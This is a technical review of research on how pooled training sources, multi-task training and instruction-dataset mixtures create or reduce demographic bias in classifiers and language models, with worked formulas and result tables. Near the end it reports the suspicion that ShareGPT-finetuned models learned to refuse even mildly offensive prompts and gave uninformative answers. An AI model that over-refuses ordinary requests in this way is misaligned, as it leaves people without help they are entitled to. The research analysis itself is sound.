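A link in the training data affects predictions only if the classifier uses it, and using it does little to improve predictions when the classifier can tell reviews from comments. In the first example, the best prediction is a 70% chance of being positive for an obvious review and 30% for an obvious comment, whether or not the text mentions the group.

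A short template sentence may not reveal its domain. The group name then becomes evidence about the domain. Of the pooled texts that mention the group, 83% are comments, compared with 36% of the others. An ideal classifier with nothing else to go on would weight the two domains accordingly:

$$0.83 \times 0.30 + 0.17 \times 0.70 \approx 0.37 \qquad 0.36 \times 0.30 + 0.64 \times 0.70 \approx 0.56$$

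These are the pooled rates again. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a software package for testing text classifiers on pooled data, express the same idea as a general formula. For features *x* that have no connection to the label except through the source *z*, the prediction is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The more the rest of the text reveals about its source, the less the group name affects the ideal prediction. The table shows this prediction for the first example when the other words don't indicate sentiment but are more typical of reviews.

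| How much more common the other words are in reviews | Group mentioned | Group not mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both | 37% | 56% | 19 points |
| 9 times | 56% | 68% | 12 points |
| 99 times | 68% | 70% | 2 points |

A model could therefore ignore the group in full-length reviews and still show a clear gap on templates. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result, and a finetuned network may not behave like an ideal classifier. The inference also applies mainly to neutral sentences, because in a sentence like "Everyone hates Jewish women" the verb largely determines the prediction.

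Templates may contain domain cues too. The word "summit" suggests politics, and grammar can also be a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) reports that language models learn to associate sentence structure with domains, sometimes strongly enough to override a prompt's meaning. If a template's grammar resembles that of comments, a classifier might treat every version of it as a comment, so swapping group names would have little effect.

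Neural networks can recognise where text comes from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained classifiers to identify which of several pretraining datasets a passage came from. All the datasets were filtered versions of the same web crawl, yet the classifiers did much better than a person could, using differences in formatting, vocabulary and content. Reviews and political comments should be far easier to tell apart. Models' embeddings of whole texts also contain source information, and *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that removing it reduces bias in similarity and clustering results when researchers pool collections.

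A classifier that recognises the domain can still be unfair, because it may rely on the domain too heavily and miss positive comments, since comments are usually negative. If it recognises 90% of positive reviews and 70% of positive comments, whatever group they mention, then with the counts in the first example it would recognise 76% of the positive texts that mention the group and 86% of those that don't. A comparison of error rates would show this 10-point gap, but a template test would show no bias.

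### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

The best evidence that pooled sources can mislead a classifier in this way comes from medical images. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four public collections, treating each as one hospital. Disease rates differed widely between collections. Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) appeared in 40% of the images in one collection and 6% in another.

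They trained one model on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second hospital, then tested both models on both hospitals. Nine labels and twelve ordered pairs of hospitals gave 108 comparisons, with three random seeds per model. The main measure was worst-group accuracy over four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. These groups were not demographic, and the models were image classifiers.

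Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test set included patients from that hospital. When the training set stayed at its original size, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other comparisons had come from having more images. At a fixed size, the pooled models also trained on fewer images from the first hospital, which may explain part of the difference.

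Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to a spurious correlation, a link that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the prediction. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, a model can gain accuracy by leaning towards "diseased" for A's images and "healthy" for B's. This shortcut raises accuracy on A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, but lowers it on A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones. The researchers found this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell. In 44 of the 47, the worst group was one the shortcut would misclassify.

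The models had enough information to use such a shortcut. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal representations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals the networks had never seen. The same representations gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on disease. A network trained to recognise the hospital could tell some pairs of collections apart using only an eight-by-eight-pixel square at the centre of the image.

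For most diseases, adding a second hospital's data did more damage the lower that hospital's disease rate was relative to the first's. The shortcut could explain this, but so could a simpler effect, in which adding mostly healthy patients lowers the overall disease rate and makes the classifier less likely to diagnose disease in any patient, at either hospital. The pattern in the 37 comparisons is better evidence for the shortcut because the changes went in opposite directions for different hospitals and diagnoses.

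Adding hospitals nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often reduced it for pneumonia, even though disease rates differed substantially between hospitals for both. Pneumonia is harder to detect, and the researchers suggest that a model gains more from knowing the hospital when it has weak evidence of the disease. By analogy, a sentiment classifier might rely on the domain or the group most when the sentiment is hard to detect.

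### Patient subgroups

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) followed up this work in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records of intensive-care patients at 12 US hospitals. They predicted whether patients would die and compared accuracy across patient subgroups. They also devised a score for how much two hospitals' data differ, and used it to choose which hospitals to add.

For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the gap between the best and worst subgroups from 0.329 to 0.050 and raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals widened the gap to 0.414. For another hospital, adding data from the three most similar ones widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448 and lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues suspect that small subgroups caused the contradictory results, since each test set had only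 400 patients. They did not test whether differences in death rates between hospitals were responsible.

Adding more data about a subgroup did not reliably improve accuracy for it. In experiments on intensive-care data, Tan, Shen and Chen also added only one subgroup's patients from another hospital. The number of such patients available at that hospital did not predict how its data would affect accuracy for the subgroup.

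### Balancing label rates across sources

The second term in the formula is zero when every source has the same share of positive labels, so a researcher can remove it by equalizing that share. In the first example, the researcher could keep 300 positive and 300 negative texts from each domain, chosen at random. Texts that mention the group and texts that don't would then both be positive half the time. This would discard 800 of the 2,000 texts.

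Unlike equalising how often the sources mention the group, equalising the label rates sets the second term to zero for every group at once, including groups that nobody thought to check. It also doesn't require finding out which texts mention which groups. However, it doesn't change the first term, so if comments that mention the group are more negative than other comments, the balanced pool will still contain that link.

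Compton and colleagues tried this on their X-rays by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower disease rate. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital had hurt, but training on the balanced pair beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made the pooled model worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital had not hurt, probably because it removed useful data.

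When the training sets were the same size, the balanced pool did worse than the single hospital in 16% of comparisons, and the unbalanced pool did worse in 51%. Without that size control, the balanced pool did worse in 27%. Balancing also raised the overall disease rate in the training data, which by itself could make a model miss fewer diseased patients, so some of the improvement may not have come from breaking the link between hospital and disease.

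Balancing can fail even when data is plentiful, because sources with the same overall rate of positive labels can still differ among texts that contain a particular word. For example, "sick" might usually be praise in tweets and a complaint in restaurant reviews, even though half the texts in each source are positive. Knowing the source then helps predict the label of a text containing "sick", though it doesn't help in general. If the text doesn't otherwise make its source clear, a group name that is more common in tweets could still push the model toward predicting a positive label.

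Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work on how balancing can fail when the input doesn't fully reveal the source. Their results offer some support for this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), where the models' representations were also the least informative about the hospital, identifying it 93% of the time rather than 99%.

Sometimes balancing is impossible because a label occurs in only one source. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) examines a classifier with 16 labels from eight studies, where each label occurs in only one study. Knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with about 12% for knowing the domain in the example of reviews and comments. A developer who adds a hate forum to a collection of harmless news articles creates a similar problem, which discarding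 texts can't fix.

### Tests on text

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) later tested the same mechanism on language in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They combined clinical notes on pain patients at the University of Washington with notes on intensive-care patients from a public database. The notes recorded drug abuse for 41.1% of the first set and 19.8% of the second, probably because of how the notes had been selected. The researchers trained classifiers on samples in which those rates were 50% and 20%, then varied the balance between the two sources in the test data.

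As more of the positive cases came from the intensive-care notes, ordinary classifiers got worse. An adjustment borrowed from causal statistics made them more stable. It gives the classifier the source as an extra input during training, then averages its predictions over the possible sources:

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Unlike the earlier formula, this one uses *P*(*z*) instead of *P*(*z*|*x*). Each source gets a fixed weight, so the words of a text can't change the prediction merely by indicating its source. In the example of reviews and comments, the adjusted prediction for a neutral template would be 50%, with or without the group name.

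With text represented as embeddings, the adjustment improved performance by 0.04 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the test data had shifted furthest towards intensive-care positives. When the data had shifted the other way, the adjusted classifiers did 0.01 to 0.02 worse than ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the same method could stop a classifier from using dialect as a cue if the data were divided by patients' ethnicity instead of by hospital, but they did not test this.

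*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023), by the same group, extended the test to larger models and to hate speech. On the clinical notes, performance declined less steeply with Llama 2 embeddings than with those from a much smaller model, but only slightly less steeply than with a simple record of which words were present. The hate speech results were similar. In both papers the language model stayed frozen and only a simple classifier on top of it learned from the pooled data, so neither involved finetuning in the usual sense.

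The *DeconDTN-Toolkit* experiments finetuned BERT, a language model. Tan, Sheng and colleagues selected training texts so that the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, or roughly 80% versus 20%. They reversed these rates in the test data. A classifier that guessed from the source alone would be right about 80% of the time on the training data and 20% on the test data.

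The same procedure was applied to texts that differed in another attribute, such as whether an online comment mentioned Black people. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the reversal, averaged over five seeds. The groups appear to be either the two sources or the texts with and without the attribute.

| Texts | Label | What the label was linked to | Ordinary finetuning | After discarding texts to remove the link |
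|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech data | Hateful or not | Source: a white supremacist forum or generated text | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Clinical notes | Drug abuse or not | Source: two institutions | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Genre: fiction or not | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Whether they mention Black people | 0.51 | 0.72 |

BERT clearly used the link in some of these tasks. On the sentence pairs, its accuracy fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. It relied much less on the source when detecting drug abuse, perhaps because a few explicit words are usually enough to identify it. Choosing a different checkpoint from the same training run didn't solve the problem, even when the choice was based on the test data.

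Discarding texts worked better on average than repeating the rarer kinds of text, and better than all the more elaborate methods Tan, Sheng and colleagues tested, although by these proportions it leaves only about two fifths of the training set. This result favours balancing more than the X-ray study's does, but the comparison is also easier. No model was trained on one source, so the experiment can't show whether a balanced mixture beats single-domain finetuning.

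These experiments also don't test the whole mechanism. The researchers directly linked the label to the source in the hate speech data and to a group in the online comments. In the example of reviews and comments, the link to the group arises because the sources have different label rates. Testing that would require finetuning one model on each domain, one on the plain pool and one on a pool with equal label rates, then swapping group names in both short neutral sentences and longer texts. If the reasoning is right, the plain pool should produce the largest gap, mostly on the short sentences, and equalising the label rates should remove much of it.

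## Training on two tasks at once, with and without a fairness penalty

When two datasets share one output layer, differences in their label rates can lead the model to associate a demographic group with a label, as in the example of reviews and comments. Multi-task learning trains one model on both datasets but gives each task its own output layer. The tasks can then have different labels, such as toxic or harmless for one and happy or sad for the other.

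### One encoder and two output layers

The shared part of the model, called the encoder, is usually the pretrained network. It turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each task, called a head, turns those numbers into a prediction. Training minimises the sum of the average errors on tasks A and B:

$$L = L_A(\theta_s, \theta_a) + L_B(\theta_s, \theta_b)$$

Here θₛ stands for the encoder's weights, and θₐ and θ_b for the weights of the heads for tasks A and B. Errors on each task change the encoder and that task's head, so the tasks influence each other only through the encoder.

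Pooling two datasets can create a correlation between demographic group and label. Giving each task its own head avoids this, because no head learns from both sets of labels. Any correlation within either dataset remains, and the shared encoder can still carry what it learns about a group from one task to the other.

Aguirre and Dredze trained models like this on three pairs of tasks, each pair from one domain. The first pair was predicting, from notes on intensive-care patients, whether the patient would die in hospital and which medical conditions the patient had (phenotyping). The second was predicting the sentiment and topic of Trustpilot reviews. The third was detecting hate speech in the HateXplain dataset and predicting the sentiment of tweets. The demographic groups were women and men for the clinical notes, four combinations of gender and age for the reviews, and racial groups for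 the social media posts. For tweet sentiment, dialect served as a proxy for the writer's race.

The table gives ε-DEO, the largest gap between groups' prediction rates on a logarithmic scale, so lower is fairer.

| Task | Alone | Joint | Alone, with penalty | Joint, penalty on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Phenotyping | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
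| HateXplain | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| Twitter sentiment | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Review sentiment | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Review topic | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.04 | 0.86 |

### Joint training without a penalty

Plain joint training lowered ε for four tasks and raised it for two, and the average fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. If joint training had no effect and each task were equally likely to improve or worsen, four or more of the six would improve about a third of the time. The largest relative drop in ε was for predicting death, where the biggest ratio between women's and men's rates fell from about 1.28 to 1.19.

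Aguirre and Dredze conclude that joint training alone does not help fairness. This is slightly too strong, since their table shows four improvements, but those improvements are not reliable. An appendix to their paper repeats the comparison for four of the tasks and reports different figures without explaining why. There, joint training made phenotyping less fair (0.24 to 0.29) and review topic fairer (1.42 to 1.10), the reverse of the main results. Only death prediction and review sentiment became fairer both times. The paper does not report variation between random seeds, so the reversals may be noise.

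In the main results for review topic, the group with the highest F1 score also changed with joint training. When trained on topic alone, the model scored highest on reviews by men under 35 (90.3) and lowest on those by women over 45 (85.7). After joint training, it scored highest on reviews by women under 35 (91.4) and still lowest on those by women over 45 (85.9). The gap between the best and worst scores grew from 4.6 to 5.5 points.

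More recent results on depression detection are also mixed. In *U-Fair*, Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2025) used text, audio and video to predict people's answers to the eight items of a depression questionnaire, treating each item as a task. On one dataset, a single-task model diagnosed women with depression 0.47 times as often as men, and plain multi-task training raised this ratio to 0.86. On a second dataset, which the researchers consider harder, the single-task model generally performed better.

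How the tasks are weighted can reverse the direction of bias. When Cheong and colleagues let the model learn a weight for each task instead of using equal weights, the ratio on the first dataset rose from 0.86 to 1.23. Among people who were depressed, the model detected women 0.78 times as often as men with equal weights and 1.70 times as often with learned weights. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.82, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have preferred the less fair model.

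### A penalty on the other task

A fairness penalty normally requires knowing which group each training text belongs to, and most datasets lack this information. Aguirre and Dredze wanted to make task A fairer using group labels from task B alone. They added a term to the joint loss:

$$L = L_A(\theta_s, \theta_a) + L_B(\theta_s, \theta_b) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \varepsilon_B(\theta_s, \theta_b) - \varepsilon_t\big)$$

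The term ε_B is the model's ε-DEO on task B, ε_t is the gap the researcher will tolerate (zero in the experiments), and λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. Minimizing the penalty during training changes both B's head and the shared encoder. If the encoder then treats groups more alike, task A may benefit too.

Calculating ε during training is difficult because the model sees only a few texts at a time. In HateXplain, posts about Hispanic people make up 5.4% of the training data, so a batch of 16 contains fewer than one on average. The researchers therefore maintained running counts for each group across batches.

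In the table, penalising the *other* task always gave a lower ε than ordinary training on one task. More surprisingly, it also gave a lower ε than penalising the task itself in five cases, and the same ε in the sixth. F1 fell by at most 0.9 points relative to the unpenalised single-task model. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that learning both tasks together with a penalty produces representations that are fairer in general. The largest drop in ε, from 1.58 to 0.80 on HateXplain, is the least reliable because the dataset's smallest groups have few test posts.

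The way the researchers chose models also favoured the penalty. For ordinary and plain joint training, they kept the model with the highest F1 on validation data. For penalised training, they kept the model with the lowest ε that had at least 95% of the single-task F1. That choice uses group labels for task A, which the method is meant to do without. In the appendix, they also chose penalised models by fairness on task B.

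| Task | Alone | Joint | Joint with penalty, chosen by fairness on this task | Joint with penalty, chosen by fairness on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Phenotyping | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Review sentiment | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Review topic | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.11 |

Without the target task's group labels, the penalty's advantage over plain joint training disappeared. Three tasks had almost the same ε with and without the penalty, and review sentiment was clearly worse with it. The penalty may still have produced some fairer models, but finding them would have required those labels. A plain joint model chosen for low ε might have done as well, but the paper doesn't test this. Aguirre and Dredze recommend checking fairness on the target task.

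Another experiment combined a review task that had only gender labels with one that had only age labels, and applied a separate fairness penalty to each. Across the four combinations of gender and age, ε fell to 0.58 for sentiment and 0.82 for topic, slightly lower than when one task was penalised for both attributes. The method could be useful when no dataset has labels for both attributes.

### Partners from other domains

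Aguirre and Dredze paired Twitter sentiment with each of the other five tasks to test whether the two tasks need to come from similar text. They always applied the fairness penalty to the task paired with Twitter sentiment.

| Training | Group labels used in the penalty | ε-DEO on Twitter sentiment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter sentiment alone | None | 0.33 | 76.4 |
| Alone, with penalty | Race | 0.28 | 76.5 |
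| With HateXplain | Race | 0.28 | 75.5 |
| With review sentiment | Gender and age | 0.23 | 76.3 |
| With review topic | Gender and age | 0.23 | 75.7 |
| With death in hospital | Gender | 0.25 | 75.8 |
| With phenotyping | Gender | 0.32 | 75.2 |

Reviews were the best partner dataset, although HateXplain is closer in domain to the tweets. The researchers conclude that the benefit depends on how well the model learns the partner task, not on how similar the domains or tasks are. They suspect that phenotyping helped little because the joint model performed poorly on it.

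This table is the closest the paper comes to multi-domain finetuning, but it can't isolate the effect of a second domain because every model trained on two domains also had a fairness penalty. The drop from 0.33 to 0.23 could come from the reviews, the penalty or both, since the table has no model trained on tweets and reviews without the penalty. Only the HateXplain pairing was also tested without the penalty, scoring 0.37, and both of its datasets come from social media. The second datasets also differ in size, from 5,376 HateXplain posts to 58,259 reviews labelled for sentiment.

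It is odd that penalising differences by gender and age reduced a difference by race. The researchers suggest that the penalty may work partly as a general constraint on the encoder, rather than by teaching it about particular groups. The reduction could also be due to chance. The test set has 2,000 tweets for each combination of dialect and sentiment, and at an error rate near 24%, the choice of test tweets alone gives each ε a standard error of about 0.06.

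Training on the two tasks in sequence reduced bias less than training on them jointly. Aguirre and Dredze finetuned a model on Twitter sentiment with the penalty and then on HateXplain without it, using the same data as for the joint model. Both models had an F1 of 70.4, but ε was 1.42 for the sequential model and 0.80 for the joint one. Aguirre and Dredze take this as evidence that the tasks must be learned simultaneously, though they tested only one pair of tasks. The sequential model's ε was still a little below the 1.58 of the model trained on HateXplain alone, which is compatible with the finding by Jin and colleagues that later finetuning erases only part of an earlier reduction in bias.

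Fairness can also carry over between tasks that share no training. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) trained one separate model to score the fairness of a language model's reasoning, and used it to guide decisions by a small Llama 3.2 model. Without adjustment for individual tasks, the scoring model reduced disparities on three tasks and four protected attributes, with no significant loss of accuracy. Here too, the reduction came from an explicit fairness objective and not from a wider mixture of data.

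### A second task on the same text

A second task can use the same text as the first, so its effect can be studied without changing the domain. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*. They finetuned BERT to recognise toxic comments and, at the same time, to fill in hidden words in those comments, as it did in pretraining. They measured worst-group accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims and harmless comments that mention women.

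They expected filling in words to discourage shortcuts. A toxicity classifier can do well on most comments by treating "Muslim" as a sign of abuse, but reconstructing a damaged comment requires information about the rest of the text too. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers add random noise to each feature *i* and ask how much weight the best reconstruction gives it:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

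Here σᵢ² is the feature's variance within each class and μᵢ² is its squared class mean, assumed equal for the two classes. Features that vary more get more weight. In the paper's artificial data, the valid feature had a variance of 0.6 and the shortcut 0.1, with means of ±1 and a noise variance of 1. The formula gives the valid feature a weight of 0.62 and the shortcut 0.52. A classifier trained only on the main task tends to do the opposite, relying more on the less variable shortcut.

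This pull has little effect if the encoder has room for both features. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in the last shared layer, so that keeping one feature leaves less room for others. On the artificial data, joint training raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94% when the encoder was tightly restricted, but cut it from 48% to zero when the restriction was loose.

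The results on real comments were less dramatic. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds, on a subset with 13,770 training comments. For the last column, the researchers chose the best model using group labels in the validation data.

| Training | Chosen without group labels | Chosen with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 51.6 | 67.4 |
| Toxicity, with L1 | 51.6 | 66.3 |
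| Toxicity and hidden words | 58.3 | 68.5 |
| Toxicity and hidden words, with L1 | 53.7 | 69.4 |

Without L1, the second task helped on these comments but not on a set of bird photographs. With L1, it helped consistently on both datasets, but in the column without group labels L1 also removed most of the improvement. Standard deviations across seeds reached 6.6 points. Choosing the model by its performance on its worst group improved ordinary finetuning by about 16 points, far more than any second task did. This is another reason to doubt the way Aguirre and Dredze chose their penalised models.

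Adding a second task did not always help. When BERT's second task was predicting the next word instead of hidden words, its worst-group accuracy was 50.9% and 67.3%, slightly lower than with training on toxicity alone. When the researchers selected a model without pretraining and did not use group labels to select it, joint training with L1 barely changed worst-group accuracy (31.1% to 31.3%).

Another approach is to teach the model to recognise demographic groups. Faal, Yu and Schmitt (2021), in *Domain Adaptation Multi-task Deep Neural Network for Mitigating Unintended Bias*, trained BERT to detect toxicity and to identify which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities a comment mentions. All the comments came from one collection of 1.8 million. The main measure is the probability that the model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, averaged over groups with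 extra weight on those it handles badly. It rose from 0.9508 with separate training to 0.9567 with joint training.

The gaps between kinds of identity narrowed too. One score measures how well the model ranks toxic comments that don't mention a group above harmless ones that do. Its averages for each kind of identity ranged from 0.926 to 0.946 for ordinary BERT and from 0.948 to 0.959 for the multi-task model. The score rose most for sexual orientation. However, the multi-task model also received extra pretraining on the comments, so the second tasks may not account for the whole change.

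### Dialect as an extra task

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) asked whether a model that recognises African American English would judge posts in that dialect more accurately. They finetuned DeBERTa on about 45,000 online posts to predict whether a post was offensive, intentionally offensive, lewd, or aimed at a social group, and whether its author belonged to that group. They trained on one of these tasks or all five, with and without dialect detection.

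The table shows the gap in macro-F1 (the score on other posts minus the score on posts in African American English), averaged over five seeds.

| Task | One task | One task and dialect | Five tasks | Five tasks and dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Intentional | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Lewd | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Aimed at a group | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
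| Author in the group | 0.015 | −0.020 | −0.061 | −0.086 |

Training on five tasks narrowed the gap for offensiveness, widened it slightly for three tasks and reversed it for the fifth, which was to judge whether the author was in the group. The single-task model had almost no gap there because it always answered that the author was not. Adding either dialect detection or the other four tasks taught the model to recognise some authors who were in the group, and it did so more successfully on posts in African American English. Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that both multi-task learning and dialect detection make predictions fairer, but their strongest evidence is for offensiveness. The single-task model wrongly flagged 37.2% of inoffensive posts in African American English and 19.0% of others. With five tasks, the rates were 33.1% and 18.1%. Adding dialect detection to the five tasks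 undid about half of the improvement for African American English.

The dialect labels are imperfect because they come from a classifier, which the researchers trained on a separate collection of tweets. Using those tweets directly for the dialect task would have added a second data source, but the researchers expected the difference in domain to cause problems. They report that preliminary tests confirmed this, but give no figures.

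### When one task's fairness worsens another's

Two tasks can require opposite changes to the encoder. Suppose a hate speech detector flags African American English too readily, and a fairness penalty pushes the encoder to discard signs of dialect. If a sentiment classifier that shares the encoder relies on those signs to classify the same authors' tweets, it will make more errors on them.

Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *FairBranch*, call it *bias transfer* when a task is less fair under joint training than on its own, and attribute it to conflicting gradients. A gradient shows how a loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the loss. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the fairness losses of two tasks, they conflict when

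$$\nabla F_1 \cdot \nabla F_2 < 0$$

This means that a small step that reduces one loss as fast as possible increases the other. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 1) have a product of −1. The method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$\nabla F_1 \leftarrow \nabla F_1 - \frac{\nabla F_1 \cdot \nabla F_2}{\lVert \nabla F_2 \rVert^2}\,\nabla F_2$$

In the example, (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), which no longer works against the second task. FairBranch also splits the upper layers of the network into branches, so that only tasks with similar weights share a branch.

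Roy and colleagues tested joint training on US census records and photographs of celebrities, not on text. Four existing methods, designed to stop joint training from harming accuracy but without a fairness objective, produced wider gaps between groups than single-task models in 31 of 32 results averaged over tasks, by up to 0.040. FairBranch, which has a fairness objective, never had a wider average gap than the single-task models, though some individual tasks on photographs still became less fair. Predicting whether a face was "attractive" conflicted relatively little with other tasks on accuracy but more on fairness, so good joint accuracy is a poor guide to which tasks can share an encoder fairly.

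Controlling fairness on one task at a time may not achieve it on both. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alternated a fairness constraint between two simulated tasks during training, which often led to reasonable fairness on one task but a substantial violation on the other.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue in *FairMT* that constraining only the shared encoder lets each task's head reintroduce group differences in its predictions. The argument applies to Aguirre and Dredze's penalty, which acts on the encoder and the partner task's head. The target task's head is trained only to predict its labels, so it can use any group information that remains in the encoder.

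## Instruction datasets used singly and in mixtures

In instruction tuning, every task is a request with a response, so developers can pool many datasets without giving each task its own output layer. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) finetuned Meta's open LLaMA models on 12 instruction datasets separately and on two mixtures, then measured how often each finetuned model produced toxic text about 14 groups.

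### Prompts, classifier and refusals

The test, ToxiGen, consists of prompts designed to draw out toxic text about particular groups. Wang and colleagues used only the prompts meant to produce hateful text, 500 per group, and had each finetuned model complete them. The score is the percentage of completions that a RoBERTa classifier, trained to detect toxic text, labelled toxic. It therefore measures how a model responds to such prompts rather than how it writes about groups in ordinary use.

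Some of Wang and colleagues' models produced toxic text less often than the chatbots whose answers they were trained on. ChatGPT did so for 27.7% of prompts, while models finetuned on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, did so for only 5.5% at 7 billion parameters (7B) and 2.5% at 13B. Refusals count as harmless here too, and the researchers suspect that these models had learned to refuse anything even mildly offensive.

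Another test in the paper fits this explanation. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the 7B ShareGPT model gave uninformative answers 24% of the time, compared with 3% for LLaMA before finetuning. But the paper doesn't count refusals by group, so a low toxicity rate for one group could come from less hostile text or from more refusals.

### The human-written mixture and its parts

The smaller mixture combines four datasets written by people. Flan V2 consists of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, CoT contains worked reasoning, Dolly was written by Databricks employees, and Open Assistant 1 contains crowdsourced conversations. In the table, spread is the standard deviation across the 14 groups, calculated from the paper's per-group results.

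| Finetuning data | Examples | Toxic (%), 7B | Spread, 7B | Toxic (%), 13B | Spread, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 15.2 | 82.6 | 16.1 |
| Flan V2 | 100,000 | 77.5 | 12.8 | 61.4 | 17.4 |
| CoT | 100,000 | 63.0 | 13.5 | 43.9 | 16.2 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 72.1 | 25.8 | 78.9 | 17.4 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 34,795 | 39.2 | 23.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| All four | 249,806 | 51.8 | 16.3 | 76.9 | 14.2 |

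The 7B model finetuned on the mixture was less toxic than the average for models finetuned on each dataset alone, weighted by dataset size (about 66%), but the 13B model was far more toxic than the corresponding average (about 48%). The 13B mixture model was almost as toxic as the one finetuned only on Dolly, although Dolly supplied only 6% of the mixture's examples.

The mixture's spread was less erratic. At both model sizes, it fell between the lowest and highest values for the single datasets. At 7B, for example, it was well below Dolly's but above Flan V2's.

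### A low average that hides one group

The larger mixture adds ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, bringing the total to about 490,000 examples. The responses in GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca come from OpenAI's models. The next table gives the percentage of toxic completions for each group at the 7B model size.

| Group in the prompt | Before finetuning | Human-written mixture | Larger mixture | ShareGPT alone |
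|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 43.6 | 20.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black people | 94.8 | 74.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Chinese people | 85.4 | 54.4 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Jewish people | 91.2 | 61.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Latino people | 96.6 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| LGBTQ people | 75.4 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| People with mental disabilities | 98.8 | 63.0 | 26.4 | 1.0 |
| Mexicans | 91.2 | 68.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Middle Eastern people | 95.0 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
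| Muslims | 89.8 | 44.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Native Americans | 100.0 | 50.4 | 75.6 | 0.4 |
| People with physical disabilities | 92.8 | 38.8 | 15.0 | 21.6 |
| Transgender people | 63.6 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Women | 77.0 | 76.0 | 18.4 | 26.0 |
| **Overall** | 85.4 | 51.8 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| **Spread** | 15.2 | 16.3 | 19.7 | 8.2 |

Adding the three datasets cut overall toxicity from 51.8% to 10.6% but raised the rate for prompts about Native Americans from 50.4% to 75.6%. These prompts were one-fourteenth of the test but accounted for half of the larger mixture's toxic output. Without those prompts, the larger mixture and ShareGPT alone would have similar average toxicity (5.6% and 5.9%) and the same spread (8.3 points).

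It's hard to say which dataset caused this. Used alone, GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT brought the rate for Native Americans down to almost zero. Code-Alpaca left the rate at 66.8%, but it is the smallest of the three datasets added. The highest rate, 96.6%, came from Flan V2, which was already in the human-written mixture.

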